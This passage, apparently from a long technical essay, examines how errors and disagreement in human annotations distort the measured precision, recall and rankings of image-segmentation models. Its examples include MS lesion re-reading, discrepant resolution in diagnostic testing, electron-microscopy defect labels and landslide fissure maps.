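Existing labels at Basel make it possible to check the false alarms without a second review. Annotators there had also marked lesions on FLAIR, another type of MRI scan. Of the 83 false alarms on scans with these extra labels, 27 fell on a recorded white-matter lesion, 8 fell on a lesion classed as cortical on FLAIR, and 48 matched neither. The extra labels therefore explain 42% of these false alarms, mostly as class errors, whereas the Louvain reviewers explained about 90% of theirs. The two hospitals are not directly comparable, because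 the model had trained on scans from Basel but not from Louvain, but the gap is large enough to raise the question of whether the Louvain reviewers were too generous.

On six test scans from the strongest scanner at the National Institutes of Health, the model produced 42 false alarms, 18 of them on lesions that the raters had been unable to place in either class. These appear to be the "potential lesions" that Molchanova and colleagues left out of the evaluation. It seems that they removed these lesions from the ground truth but did not mark them as regions to ignore, so the model still lost precision for detecting them. LUNA16's approach of ignoring such regions would have reduced the count to 24 false alarms.

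### What the controls say about the reviewers

Eighteen of the false alarms came from patients with other diseases, so they show how readily each reviewer saw MS. Reviewer 1 classified 15 of them (83.3%) as lesions, and reviewer 2 classified 6 (33.3%). These were presumably classified as MS lesions, although the patients did not have MS, because the questionnaire's only other lesion category was vascular, which the study counts separately.

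Reviewer 1 therefore accepted 95% of the false alarms in MS patients and 83% of those in the other patients, which suggests that this reviewer would have accepted most marks of this kind. Reviewer 2 accepted 88% and 33%, and so distinguished much more clearly between the two groups. Molchanova and colleagues attribute the difference between the reviewers to their different experience with these diseases and to the small sample. The marks in the other patients may also have been real lesions with a cause other than MS, which can look the same on a scan. Even so, the headline figure of 95.4% comes from Reviewer 1, who distinguished less between the groups.

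The reviewers judged that 40.8% and 62% of the recorded lesions the model had missed were not MS lesions. Strangely, they accepted the model's false alarms far more often than these recorded lesions. Taken at face value, this would mean that the ground truth marks many lesions that aren't real and that the model's true recall is well above 0.40.

A simpler explanation for at least some of these rejections is that the reviewers saw only MP2RAGE scans, whereas the Louvain annotators had used two types of scan to find lesions. A lesion that showed up mainly on the other type could look like healthy tissue to the reviewers. In *Quantifying cortical lesions in multiple sclerosis MRI datasets*, readers who worked from one enhanced image detected 86.0% of the lesions found by reviewing all the scan types simultaneously, which suggests that the effect is real but modest. The model also had only the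 MP2RAGE scans. The re-reading therefore favoured the model, because the reviewers could not see lesions that its input did not show.

The confidence ratings fit this account. Both reviewers were significantly less confident about the misses than about the hits, but only reviewer 1 was also less confident about the false alarms. The reviewers often gave small size, unclear involvement of the cortex and the need for another type of scan as reasons. *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors* (2025) reports that a model's uncertainty about cortical lesions also depended strongly on their size, shape and cortical involvement. If the same lesions are difficult for models and people, both will probably miss some of the same ones.

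The outlines probably did not show the reviewers which marks came from the model. Hits and misses carried the annotators' outlines and false alarms carried the model's, but the reviewers wanted to correct about 30% of the outlines among both hits and false alarms.

### Were the reviewers the original annotators?

Three people had labelled the Louvain scans: a neuroscientist with three years' experience and two neurologists with five and ten. The two reviewers' descriptions exactly match those of the neuroscientist and the less experienced neurologist, so they were probably the same people, although Molchanova and colleagues do not say so. They anonymised the patients to make particular patients and lesions harder to recognise, which makes most sense if the reviewers had seen the scans before.

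If the reviewers were the original annotators, their verdicts are good evidence of oversight, because they would be accepting cortical lesions that they had left out themselves. New reviewers might accept the same marks only because they define a lesion more loosely. But the original annotators would bring the same habits to both readings, so the review could not reveal a kind of lesion that they always ignore. They would also have rejected about half of the lesions that the model missed, which they had helped to put in the ground truth. The restriction to one type of scan would then be a more likely cause of those rejections, because they had more information the first time.

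### Estimating the corrected precision

Suppose a model has precision P and reviewers accept a share q of its false alarms. If every hit is correct, the corrected precision is:

P′ = P + (1 − P) · q

For the Louvain MS patients, P is 0.577. Reviewer 1 accepted 26.6% of the false alarms as cortical lesions, so P′ = 0.577 + 0.423 × 0.266 ≈ 0.69. The table also shows the results under looser rules.

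| Marks that count as correct | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those matching the original labels | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Also false alarms judged cortical | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Also those judged unclear | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Also those judged white-matter lesions | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The second row is the fairest for a model whose task is to find cortical lesions. The last row is for a different task, and scoring a model that way would also require counting every white-matter lesion it did not mark as a miss.

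These figures are approximate because the published precision is an average over patients, so a patient with one detection counts as much as a patient with twenty, while the reviewers' percentages pool all the false alarms. If the accepted ones came mainly from a few patients with many detections, the average would rise by less than the formula gives. Molchanova and colleagues summarise their result by saying that up to 50% of the false alarms were overlooked cortical lesions, which is reviewer 2's figure, while reviewer 1's is 27%.

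### Why it is not enough to re-read the disagreements

Re-reading only the cases where a model and its annotators disagree can reveal annotation errors, but it leaves any mistakes they share in the ground truth. Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a third test on the cases where the two disagree, and correct the older test's results accordingly. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), reports that experts typically advise against the procedure because its estimates are biased.

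The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The guidance gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have a disease. The new test detects 44 of the 51, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. The older test is positive for 44 people, some of whom don't have the disease, and the new test is also positive for 40 of them, or 90.9%.

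The two tests disagree about nine people, and a perfect third test shows that the new test is right about eight of them. After the corrections, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the disease, or 97.8%. The corrections raise the overestimate from about 5 points to about 12, because the two tests are both wrong about seven other people, six of whom have the disease, and people don't get the third test when the first two agree.

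Such corrections cannot reduce the agreement between the two tests, because they only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that the new test would look better even if a coin flip replaced the third test.

Model A in the 100-defect example shows the same pattern. Of its 25 false alarms, 15 were real defects, so a perfect re-reading corrects its precision from 0.75 to the true value of 0.90. The re-reading also raises its measured recall from 0.94 to 0.95, slightly further from the true value of 0.90. The ground truth now contains 95 defects, of which A finds 90, but it still lacks the five that both A and the annotators missed.

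Re-reading only one model's marks also biases the comparison against other models. Suppose model C, like A, finds 75 of the 80 labelled defects and 15 of the 20 omitted ones, and marks 10 places where there is no defect. But only 10 of its 15 omitted defects are among those that A found. If experts re-read only A's false alarms, C's other five correct detections still count as false alarms. A's F1 becomes 0.92 and C's only 0.87, although both should be 0.90. An evaluator can reduce this bias by pooling the marks of several models before the review.

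Re-reading the misses as well as the false alarms does not solve the problem. McKinley, Wepfer and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Simultaneous lesion and brain segmentation in Multiple Sclerosis using deep neural networks*, using scans of 32 people with MS. The model segmented white-matter lesions, on which the two original annotators agreed poorly (F1 of 0.42). A third person prepared a consensus label under supervision. Two experts then judged every disagreement between the model and the consensus without knowing which had produced each mark, although one of the experts had supervised the consensus.

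The experts accepted 137 of the model's 372 false alarms (37%) as real lesions. They rejected 579 of its 777 misses (75%) as labelling mistakes, such as healthy grey matter or imaging artefacts labelled as lesions. Applying both corrections would raise the model's precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.71 to 0.91.

But McKinley and colleagues did not have the experts re-read the lesions on which the model and the consensus agreed. The experts had rejected at least 21% of all the lesions in the ground truth, so some of the agreed lesions are probably not real either. If a tenth of them were not, the model's precision would be about 0.80, lower than before the corrections. Any lesions that both the model and the annotators missed would also reduce its recall.

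### Checking the agreements too

According to the FDA, an estimate is unbiased only if evaluators check at least some of the cases where the tests agree, and do so with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified forms of discrepancy analysis that retest a sample of the agreements, but they consider it unproven that these modifications remove the bias.

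Molchanova and colleagues partly met the first condition, since their 50 hits are a sample of the places where the model and the annotators both saw a lesion. They could have used the share of hits that the reviewers rejected to lower the corrected precision, but did not. They also did not sample the places where neither had marked anything. That is harder, because a scan has no list of blank places to draw from and an expert has to search it from scratch. The search may also find few defects. In the 100-defect example, a perfect search of a random fifth of the images would, on average, find one of the five hidden defects.

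None of these re-readings met the second condition, because the experts looked at scans again, and a scan may not show every lesion. The FDA holds that a third test that is not a reference standard provides "little or no useable information" about a new test's performance. That seems too strict for segmentation, where the ground truth was already an expert opinion. A second opinion cannot establish the model's true recall, but it can at least separate marks that the experts accept once they see them from marks that they still dispute.

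Laboratories still differ in how they report such results. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, which evaluated a test for two pneumonia-causing bacteria, retested only the discordant samples. For one of the bacteria, sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* also reports improved agreement after retesting, although 34 of its 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the retest results but calculates performance from the original data, as the FDA recommends.

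Molchanova and colleagues also kept the original precision in their tables and reported the re-reading separately. Their conclusion that the F1 scores should be read as lower bounds does not follow. Counting the false alarms that were real lesions as correct raises F1, but any lesions that both the model and the annotators missed would lower it, and nobody searched for those.

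## Electron micrographs of metals: defect labels from different experts

In the re-readings of lung and brain scans, experts reviewed marks that a model had already made. In *Performance, Successes and Limitations of Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation of Multiple Defects*, a study of radiation damage in metal, two groups of annotators instead labelled the same images from scratch. Jacobs, Shen and colleagues (2021) then trained one model on each set of labels. The two models scored about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the choice of expert made little difference.

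### Loops and black dots

Neutrons and ions knock atoms out of place in a crystal. The displaced atoms and the gaps they leave gather into flat clusters, each bounded by a dislocation loop. These loops harden a metal and make it less ductile, so nuclear engineers count and measure them in electron micrographs to predict how reactor parts will age.

The images in this study show irradiated alloys of iron, chromium and aluminium, with defects appearing dark on a light background. The annotators sorted the defects into three classes:

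- ⟨111⟩ loops, which appear as open ellipses with a single outline
- ⟨100⟩ loops, which have a double outline when they face the viewer and look like a solid dark line or narrow ellipse when seen edge-on
- black dots, which are small, solid round spots and can be loops of either kind

The numbers in brackets give the direction in which the loop has shifted the crystal.

Small defects are hard to classify. Li, Field and Morgan (2018), in *Automated defect analysis in electron microscopic images*, note that below about 10 nm, telling an open loop from a black dot becomes a matter of interpretation. *Improving Combined Detection and Classification of TEM Defects* (2026) reports that ⟨100⟩ loops mostly appear edge-on, as lines, and a very short line looks much like a dot. Longer lines resemble line dislocations, which were in the metal before irradiation and count as background. A dark spot may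 also be an artefact, such as image noise or damage from the ion beam used to thin the sample.

### The same images, labelled twice

Both groups labelled the same 107 images, 22 of which served as the test set.

| | Group 1, all images | Group 2, all images | Group 1, test images | Group 2, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨100⟩ loops | 715 | 754 | 128 | 134 |
| ⟨111⟩ loops | 2,353 | 2,395 | 444 | 440 |
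| Black dots | 2,314 | 1,904 | 479 | 356 |
| Total | 5,382 | 5,053 | 1,051 | 930 |

The groups' loop counts differ by less than 6%, but group 2 marked 18% fewer black dots than group 1 overall and 26% fewer in the test images (356 versus 479). Jacobs and colleagues say that group 1 labelled as black dots many spots that group 2 left unlabelled, so the groups disagreed about whether a defect was present as well as about its class. Even if group 1 had marked all of group 2's test dots, the F1 between the groups for black dots would be only 2·356 / (479 + 356), or 0.85.

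Nobody rechecked these spots, so it is unclear how many are disputed defects and how many are simple mistakes. The paper calls both groups domain experts, but eight of the ten people credited with annotation worked in computer science or electrical and computer engineering. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the annotators' training.

### What the two columns compare

The model was Mask R-CNN, which proposes boxes that may contain a defect, then classifies and outlines the defect in each. Jacobs and colleagues trained one copy on group 1's labels for 85 images and another on group 2's, then tested each copy against the same group's labels for the other 22 images. Each column below therefore compares a model with the group whose labels it was trained on.

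| | Model 1 against group 1 | Model 2 against group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding defects of any class | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| F1 for class: ⟨100⟩ loops | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| F1 for class: ⟨111⟩ loops | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| F1 for class: black dots | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Density error: ⟨100⟩ loops | 10.9% | 18.7% |
| Density error: ⟨111⟩ loops | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Density error: black dots | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Size error: ⟨100⟩ loops | 5.6% | 4.3% |
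| Size error: ⟨111⟩ loops | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Size error: black dots | 7.4% | 15.4% |

The first row ignores class and counts an IoU of 0.3 as a match. The class scores cover only defects the model found in the right place, so a black dot it missed altogether does not lower them. Density is the number of defects per unit area. Density and size errors compare the model's totals and averages with those in the labels, whether or not individual defects match.

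Jacobs and colleagues say the columns differ no more than repeated runs of one model do. This holds for the averages but not for the black dots. In three runs on group 1's labels, the density error for black dots ranged from 16.3% to 19.2% and the size error from 5.6% to 7.4%. Between the columns, the density error differs by about 11 percentage points and the size error by about 8. The column with the higher density error has the lower size error, and F1 reflects neither difference.

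The lower density error does not mean that group 2's labels were better. Most of model 1's error comes from a single image in which it badly undercounted the black dots. When Jacobs and colleagues split group 1's images into training and test sets in five different ways, the error ranged from 1.2% to 33.7%.

### Learning the annotators' habits

Two models could score equally well because the differences between their annotators hardly mattered, or because each model had learned its own annotators' habits, so that one marked many faint spots and the other marked few. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a model will probably learn an annotator's consistent bias.

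Scoring each model against the other group's labels would separate these explanations. Jacobs and colleagues do not report this, but their figures allow a rough version for the black dots. A density error of 16.28% on 479 dots is 78 dots, and 5.06% on 356 is 18 dots. Since model 1's error was mostly an undercount, it must have marked about 401. Model 2 marked either 338 or 374, but the paper does not report whether its count was too low or too high.

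| | Black dots marked | Error against group 1 | Error against group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 401 | −16% | +13% |
| Model 2 | 338 or 374 | −29% or −22% | −5% or +5% |

Model 2's error rises from 5% to at least 22% when it is tested against different experts' labels and nothing else changes. Model 2 also marked fewer dots than model 1, which is consistent with having learned group 2's stricter labeling. But the models' counts differ by only 27 or 63 dots, while their annotators' counts differ by 123, so the models may have only partly learned the annotators' habits.

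The same explanation fits Li and colleagues' earlier study, which covered only open elliptical loops. Two of its authors labelled both the training and the test images. On six test images, the model reached a recall of 0.842 and a precision of 0.837 against their labels, while five other experts averaged 0.804 and 0.790. Li and colleagues describe the model's performance as better than the human average, though they concede that the test does not settle which is more accurate. The model may simply have been better at imitating the two authors who made the labels. It had learned from thousands of their decisions, whereas the five experts had only a tutorial video, which the same two authors had made, according to the study's supplemental information.

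Some evidence suggests, however, that a model gains little from learning its annotators' habits. *Accelerating Domain-Aware Electron Microscopy Analysis Using Deep Learning Models with Synthetic Data* (Lynch, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) compared two models for finding cavities, the tiny voids that make irradiated metal swell. One was trained on human labels and the other on synthetic images, made by adding simulated cavities to real backgrounds that contained none. Both reached an F1 of 0.71 against human labels on 20 real images. If learning the annotators' habits helped much in this test, the model trained on human labels should have scored higher. But Lynch and colleagues matched the sizes of the synthetic cavities to those in the human-labelled training set, so the other model could have learned indirectly how small a cavity the annotators would mark.

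### Scoring density, size and hardening

A materials scientist often needs the number and size of the defects more than their exact outlines. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also scored their model on how much the defects would harden the metal, using a standard formula:

Δσ = M α μ b √(ρd)

Here Δσ is the increase in strength, ρ is the number of defects per unit volume and d is their diameter. M, μ and b are constants for the alloy, and α measures how strongly each class of defect acts as an obstacle. The total increase is either the sum of the three classes' contributions or the square root of the sum of their squares.

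Across the test images, hardening ranged from about 50 to 200 megapascals (MPa), and the model's average error was 16 MPa by the first method and 11 MPa by the second. The "true" hardening was calculated from the human labels with the same formula, so these errors still measure agreement with annotators. A mechanical test of the metal would provide an independent standard, although the formula could then add error of its own.

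In the hardening formula, errors of class can matter more than differences in count. Because of the square root, group 2's 26% fewer black dots would lower the dots' contribution by only 14% if their average size stayed the same. Jacobs and colleagues set α at 0.10 for black dots and 0.32 for ⟨100⟩ loops, so a set of dots mislabeled as ⟨100⟩ loops of the same size would appear to harden the metal 3.2 times as much.

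Labels may underestimate defect density even when all annotators agree on them. *Dislocation loop line density analysis*, a study of irradiated zirconium alloys, reports that X-ray measurements usually find more dislocations in irradiated materials than electron microscopy does, and suggests that the smallest loops go undetected in micrographs.

### When the count is right and the detections are wrong

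False alarms raise a count and misses lower it, so the two can cancel. Suppose an image has 50 black dots, all correctly labelled. Model D marks 50 spots, of which 35 are real dots and 15 are background. Its density error is zero, but its F1 is 0.70. Model E marks 40 spots, all real dots. Its density is 20% too low, but its F1 is 0.89.

Suppose a cleaner piece of metal has only 10 dots and the same background. If model D again finds 70% of the dots and makes 15 false alarms, its count is 22, more than twice the true number. Model E finds 8, which is again 20% too low, and a scientist could correct for such a consistent bias. Model D's density score is perfect only on images where its false alarms happen to equal the number of dots it misses.

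Checking the average size can expose some of these cases. If the 15 dots that model D missed in the first image measure 4 nm and everything else measures 8 nm, the true average is 6.8 nm, but the average from model D's output is 8 nm, which is 18% too high. If the false alarms are the same size as the misses, the average is right too.

In one of Jacobs and colleagues' five splits, the model similarly reported the exact number of ⟨100⟩ loops, 118, although its class F1 for them was only 0.74. For black dots in the same split, the class F1 was 0.86 but the count was off by a third. *Multi defect detection and analysis of electron microscopy images with deep learning* (2021) tested an earlier model on similar images and also found that a good score on one measure can conceal a poor score on another. That model correctly classified 94% of the black dots it located and overestimated their average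 size by only 11%, but its density estimate was 46% too high.

A density score is therefore useful alongside F1 but is not a replacement for it.

### Newer studies of annotator variation

In *Improving U-Net Confidence on TEM Image Data*, Ochoa, Xu and Wang (2025) looked for a score that did not depend on labels. Their models traced the boundaries between crystal grains in uranium dioxide, a nuclear fuel. None of the models achieved an F1 above 0.75, and the paper shows examples of boundaries that are visible in the micrograph and detected by the model but missing from the annotation. Ochoa and colleagues proposed counting the closed, roughly convex grains that the predicted boundaries form. By this measure, their best model found 64% more grains than a basic one and about 300 more than the annotators.

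A higher grain count is not necessarily better, because a false boundary across a large grain can split it in two, which raises the count and lowers the average grain size. Precision was lowest where the grain count was highest, which would happen if the models were finding boundaries the annotators had missed or if they were marking false ones. Ochoa and colleagues do not report a blinded re-reading of the extra boundaries, which could have shown which explanation was right.

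In a 2025 journal article, Lynch and colleagues measured how far experts differ in estimating swelling, a quantity that engineers use. Six experts and the two models marked cavities in five images, and the researchers calculated the swelling implied by each set of marks. The standard deviation of the experts' normalised estimates was 0.08 on one image and 0.44 on another, and the experts disagreed most on images full of small cavities. Average errors against the designated ground truth were 21% for the experts, 16% for the model trained on human labels and 21% for the one trained on synthetic images. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the models cannot be told apart from the experts, but that standard is easy to meet on images where the experts disagree this much.

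Lynch and colleagues also found a fault in labels that some of them had used in an earlier study. Both models scored an F1 below 0.6 on one of the 20 test images. When the team inspected that image, they judged that the annotators had marked far too many cavities. Its cavities were also unusually small, which probably contributed to the low scores.

Bruno, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty in Transmission Electron Microscopy Images of Irradiation Defects*, a conference abstract on annotators' errors, that F1 fell by 20% when defects were narrower than 5% of the image. Defects that small are common. In more than half of Lynch and colleagues' 20 test images, the average cavity was narrower than that.

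## Ground fissures: thirteen annotators and the ranking of detectors

Jacobs and colleagues kept the two sets of labels for their micrographs separate. When there are more annotators, evaluators usually merge the labels into one ground truth and have to choose a rule for doing so. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, tested how much that choice matters. Their study appeared in a journal in 2016, and its detectors are now dated, but evaluators still merge labels by the same rules.

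### One image, thirteen maps

The drone image shows part of the Super-Sauze landslide in the southern French Alps, where the moving ground has opened fissures several pixels wide. Thirteen people marked every pixel they believed belonged to a fissure. Two were geomorphologists who knew the site, five knew something about how fissures form or how to detect them, and six had no prior knowledge. All had a short introduction to fissures, then worked independently for two to three hours.

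All thirteen annotators agreed on only about 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked. Unanimity is a strict test because a single dissenter breaks it, but pairs of annotators did not agree well either, with an average F1 of 0.42.

Expertise did not explain the differences. When Lampert and colleagues grouped the annotators by how well their maps matched, each group contained a mix of experience levels. They also identified three outliers, who agreed unusually little with everyone else. One was a novice, but the other two had experience recognising such fissures in the field. Discarding outliers may therefore remove the work of experienced annotators. Lampert and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the only accurate annotator would be the outlier.

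Agreement was much higher on a satellite image of Nova Friburgo in Brazil, where five people familiar with landslide mapping outlined the areas hit by landslides. The F1 between pairs of annotators averaged 0.80 and never fell below 0.72. Their shared background may have helped, but so did the shape of the landslides. Annotators tend to disagree along borders, and a fissure is nearly all border. If two people trace the same 3-pixel-wide fissure 2 pixels apart, their F1 is 0.33, while the same shift on a landslide 100 pixels wide gives 0.98. When Lampert and colleagues looked only at the outlines of the landslides, agreement fell steeply too. So some of the disagreement about fissures is about their exact position rather than whether they exist, but the pixel counts don't show how much.

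### A reassuring error rate

Lampert and colleagues checked the labels with a formula that Smyth published in 1996. It gives the lowest average error rate that the annotators could have, whatever the truth is:

ē ≥ (1 / XYN) · Σ min{A(x,y), N − A(x,y)}

X and Y are the width and height of the image in pixels, N is the number of annotators, and A(x,y) is the number who marked the pixel at (x,y). If 5 of the 13 marked a pixel, either those 5 are wrong or the other 8 are, so at least 5 people made an error there. The formula adds up these minimum errors over all pixels and divides by the total number of decisions. The real error rate is higher if the majority is wrong about any pixel.

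For the fissures, the bound is 1.26%, well below the 10% that Smyth suggests as the maximum for acceptable data. The bound is low because most of the image is bare ground that nobody marked, and those pixels add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor.

The published sensitivities and specificities imply that about 1.1% of the image was marked by a majority of the annotators. A blank map would therefore differ from the majority on about 1.1% of the pixels. The thirteen annotators differed from the majority on 1.26% of the pixels on average, so by this measure they did worse than a blank map.

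The landslide labels have almost the same bound, 1.10%, although their annotators agreed far better. The landslides marked by the majority cover about 4.5% of that image, so a blank map would have about four times the error of the average annotator. The bound also depends on the size of the panel. It was highest, at 3.11%, for two people who traced blood vessels in photographs of the retina, although their F1 was a fairly good 0.74. With only two annotators, every pixel they disagree on counts as a 50% error rate.

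### From thirteen maps to one

The simplest way to merge the maps is to count votes. Lampert and colleagues made one ground truth from the pixels that at least one annotator had marked, one from those that at least half had marked (7 of the 13), and one from those that at least three quarters had marked (10 of the 13).

By the same calculation as before, the majority vote marked 1.1% of the image as fissure, less than any of the thirteen annotators, who marked between 1.3% and 2.6%. If each person marks the obvious fissures and a different selection of faint ones, few of the faint ones get the seven votes needed for a majority. Voting also trims the edges of fissures that people traced in slightly different places.

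STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), which Warfield, Zou and Wells introduced in 2004, gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a European consensus recommendation, describes it as widely used. The difficulty is that measuring reliability requires the truth, and estimating the truth requires the reliabilities. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters*, which used STAPLE to combine outlines of the heart's left ventricle, explains that the algorithm estimates both and repeats the process until the solution is stable. In outline:

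1. Start with a guess at each annotator's sensitivity p (the share of true fissure pixels that the person marks) and specificity q (the share of background pixels that the person leaves blank).
2. For every pixel, calculate the probability that it belongs to a fissure, given who marked it and who did not.
3. Treat these probabilities as the truth and recalculate p and q for each annotator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then keep the pixels whose probability exceeds a cut-off.

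Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. If π is the share of the image that fissures cover, the odds that a pixel belongs to one are:

odds = π / (1 − π) × [p / (1 − q) for each annotator who marked it] × [(1 − p) / q for each who did not]

Measured against the majority map, the thirteen annotators had an average sensitivity of about 0.7 and an average specificity of about 0.99. If every annotator has exactly these values and fissures cover 1.7% of the image, roughly what the average annotator marked, then each mark multiplies the odds that a pixel belongs to a fissure by 70, and each blank multiplies them by 0.3. A pixel with three marks out of thirteen then has about a 4% probability of belonging to a fissure. With four marks the probability is about 90%, and with five it is more than 99.9%.

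In this example, STAPLE's first pass accepts a pixel as fissure on four or five votes, depending on the cut-off the evaluator chooses, while a majority vote requires seven. So few votes are enough because annotators rarely mark bare ground but often leave out fissure pixels. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a cut-off of 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. Either would raise the requirement here from four votes to five.

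### How the rule changes the ranking

Lampert and colleagues ran four detectors on the fissure image:

- a Gabor classifier, which learns to recognise fissures from filters that respond to lines of different widths
- a Gaussian filter, which looks for a line with a smooth, bell-shaped profile
- a centre-surround filter, which compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours
- a top-hat filter, which picks out details smaller than a disk with a radius of 4 pixels

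They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. A stricter voting rule leaves fewer fissure pixels, and precision tends to fall when the target is rarer. To keep the scores comparable, they recalculated precision as if fissures made up between 10% and 50% of the pixels and averaged over that range. This makes the scores higher than they would be at the real share of about 1%.

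| Ground truth | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | Gabor | Gaussian | Centre-surround | Top-hat |
| STAPLE | Gabor | Gaussian | Centre-surround | Top-hat |
| At least half, without the three outliers | Gabor | Gaussian | Centre-surround | Top-hat |
| At least half | Gabor | Centre-surround | Gaussian | Top-hat |
| At least three quarters | Centre-surround | Gabor | Gaussian | Top-hat |

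The centre-surround filter rises from third place to first as the voting rule gets stricter. Under the any-annotator rule, a detector has to find even the faint fissures that only one person marked. Requiring seven votes removes most of these faint fissures from the ground truth, so detectors no longer lose recall for missing them, and detections of them now count as false alarms. At ten votes, only the most obvious fissures remain.

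The centre-surround filter suits that test. Among pixels marked by at least one annotator, its output had a correlation of 0.64 with the number of votes, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other three detectors. The Gabor classifier may also have been at a disadvantage, because Lampert and colleagues trained it on part of the image using the any-annotator labels, so it had learned to mark faint fissures that the strict rule counts as background.

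When the detectors were scored against each annotator's map separately, four of the thirteen maps gave the any-annotator order and the other nine gave the majority order. The centre-surround filter ranked first under the three-quarters vote, but it did not rank first against any individual annotator's map.

Removing the outliers had an equally odd effect. The centre-surround filter ranked second against the maps of eight of the ten remaining annotators, but third against the map produced by the vote of all ten. Rounding may be part of the reason, since half of ten is five votes (50%), while half of thirteen rounds up to seven (54%).

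The choice of rule also affected the detectors' scores, which were generally higher against the majority map than against the individual annotators' maps. Annotators tended to agree on dark fissures against a light background, which are also the easiest for a filter to find. A majority vote therefore removes many of the cases that are difficult for both people and detectors. Kauppi and colleagues (2009) had recommended this kind of consensus because it gave the highest detector performance. Lampert and colleagues reject that reasoning because an easier test also raises the scores.

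The top-hat filter ranked last under every rule, and the Gabor classifier ranked first under all but the strictest. Every ground truth gave the same order for the landslides, but for the retinal blood vessels one detector came second, third or fourth depending on the rule. The choice of rule seems to matter most when annotators disagree a lot and the detectors' scores are close.

### When STAPLE fails

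For the fissures and landslides, a detector's score against the STAPLE map was roughly the average of its scores against the individual annotators. STAPLE therefore summarizes the panel's opinions better than a majority vote does, but it did not work well in every case.

With only two annotators for the blood vessels, the STAPLE map was the set of pixels that either person had marked. When two people disagree, their labels don't show which of them is right. STAPLE also did badly on everyday photographs in which five people had outlined objects. Their outlines varied so much that STAPLE and a related method gave the lowest detector scores of all the merging rules.

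Langerak and colleagues (2010) argue that STAPLE fails when annotators differ greatly in reliability, because it uses everyone's labels. Their alternative, SIMPLE, repeatedly drops annotators who seem unreliable and takes a vote among the rest. SIMPLE was more stable on the photographs, but on the fissures it overestimated performance much as the majority vote did.

A more basic problem is that STAPLE estimates each annotator's accuracy only by comparison with the other annotators. It also assumes their errors are independent. If several people habitually skip hairline fissures, their blanks count as separate pieces of evidence that there is nothing there. Lampert and colleagues mention Cooke's method, from other sciences, which weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Fissure annotators could be tested this way on a patch of ground that somebody had surveyed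 on foot.

Lampert and colleagues recommend scoring detectors against several ground truths and reporting the spread. They suggest treating the score against the any-annotator map as a lower bound on true performance and the score against a high-agreement map as an upper bound. This is a useful sensitivity check, but neither map includes fissures that all thirteen annotators missed, so the true performance can fall outside the bounds.

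### Correcting agreement for chance

Smyth's bound looks reassuring whenever most of an image is empty. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing objects instead of pixels.

KαLOS first matches annotations that refer to the same object. Two annotations can match only if the distance between them is within a limit derived from the data. To set it, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compare the distances between different people's annotations of the same image with the distances between annotations of different images, which can only overlap by chance. The limit is the distance that is equally likely in both groups. The matches then go into a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each object, and each cell contains the class the annotator chose.

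If an annotator was responsible for an image but left a cell empty, KαLOS enters "no object", which counts as a disagreement with anyone who marked an object there. If the annotator was not assigned that image or that class of object, the empty cell counts as missing data and does not affect the score. This distinction matters in large projects, where each image goes to only a few of the annotators. However, "no object" does not show whether the annotator overlooked the object or considered marking it and decided against it, so telling these cases apart requires a second look.

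The score is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement between annotators, and D_e is the rate expected if someone shuffled all the labels in the table at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. KαLOS calculates alpha for each image and averages the results.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst report an alpha of 0.91 for the layout of historical documents but only 0.37 for lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI, the source of LUNA16. They attribute the low figure to the ambiguity of medical images. But some of the gap may come from the formula for alpha, because the nodule data have only one class.

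Suppose two annotators find ten nodules between them in one scan. Both mark eight, and each misses one that the other found, so they disagree on 20% of the nodules. The table has 18 cells that contain "nodule" and 2 that contain "no object", and shuffling them would give a disagreement rate of 18.9%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 20/18.9, or about −0.06, which is slightly worse than chance. The calculation ignores the places that both annotators left blank, because a place gets a column only if somebody marks it. Document layouts have many classes, so random shuffling produces far more disagreement, and the same number of omissions lowers alpha less. Alpha is safer for comparing images or annotators within one dataset than for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes.

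KαLOS also measures each annotator's "vitality", which is the alpha of the whole panel minus the alpha without that person. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treat a negative value as a sign of noise or deviation, and suggest retraining one such annotator. This calls for caution, because two of the three outliers in the fissure study had field experience.

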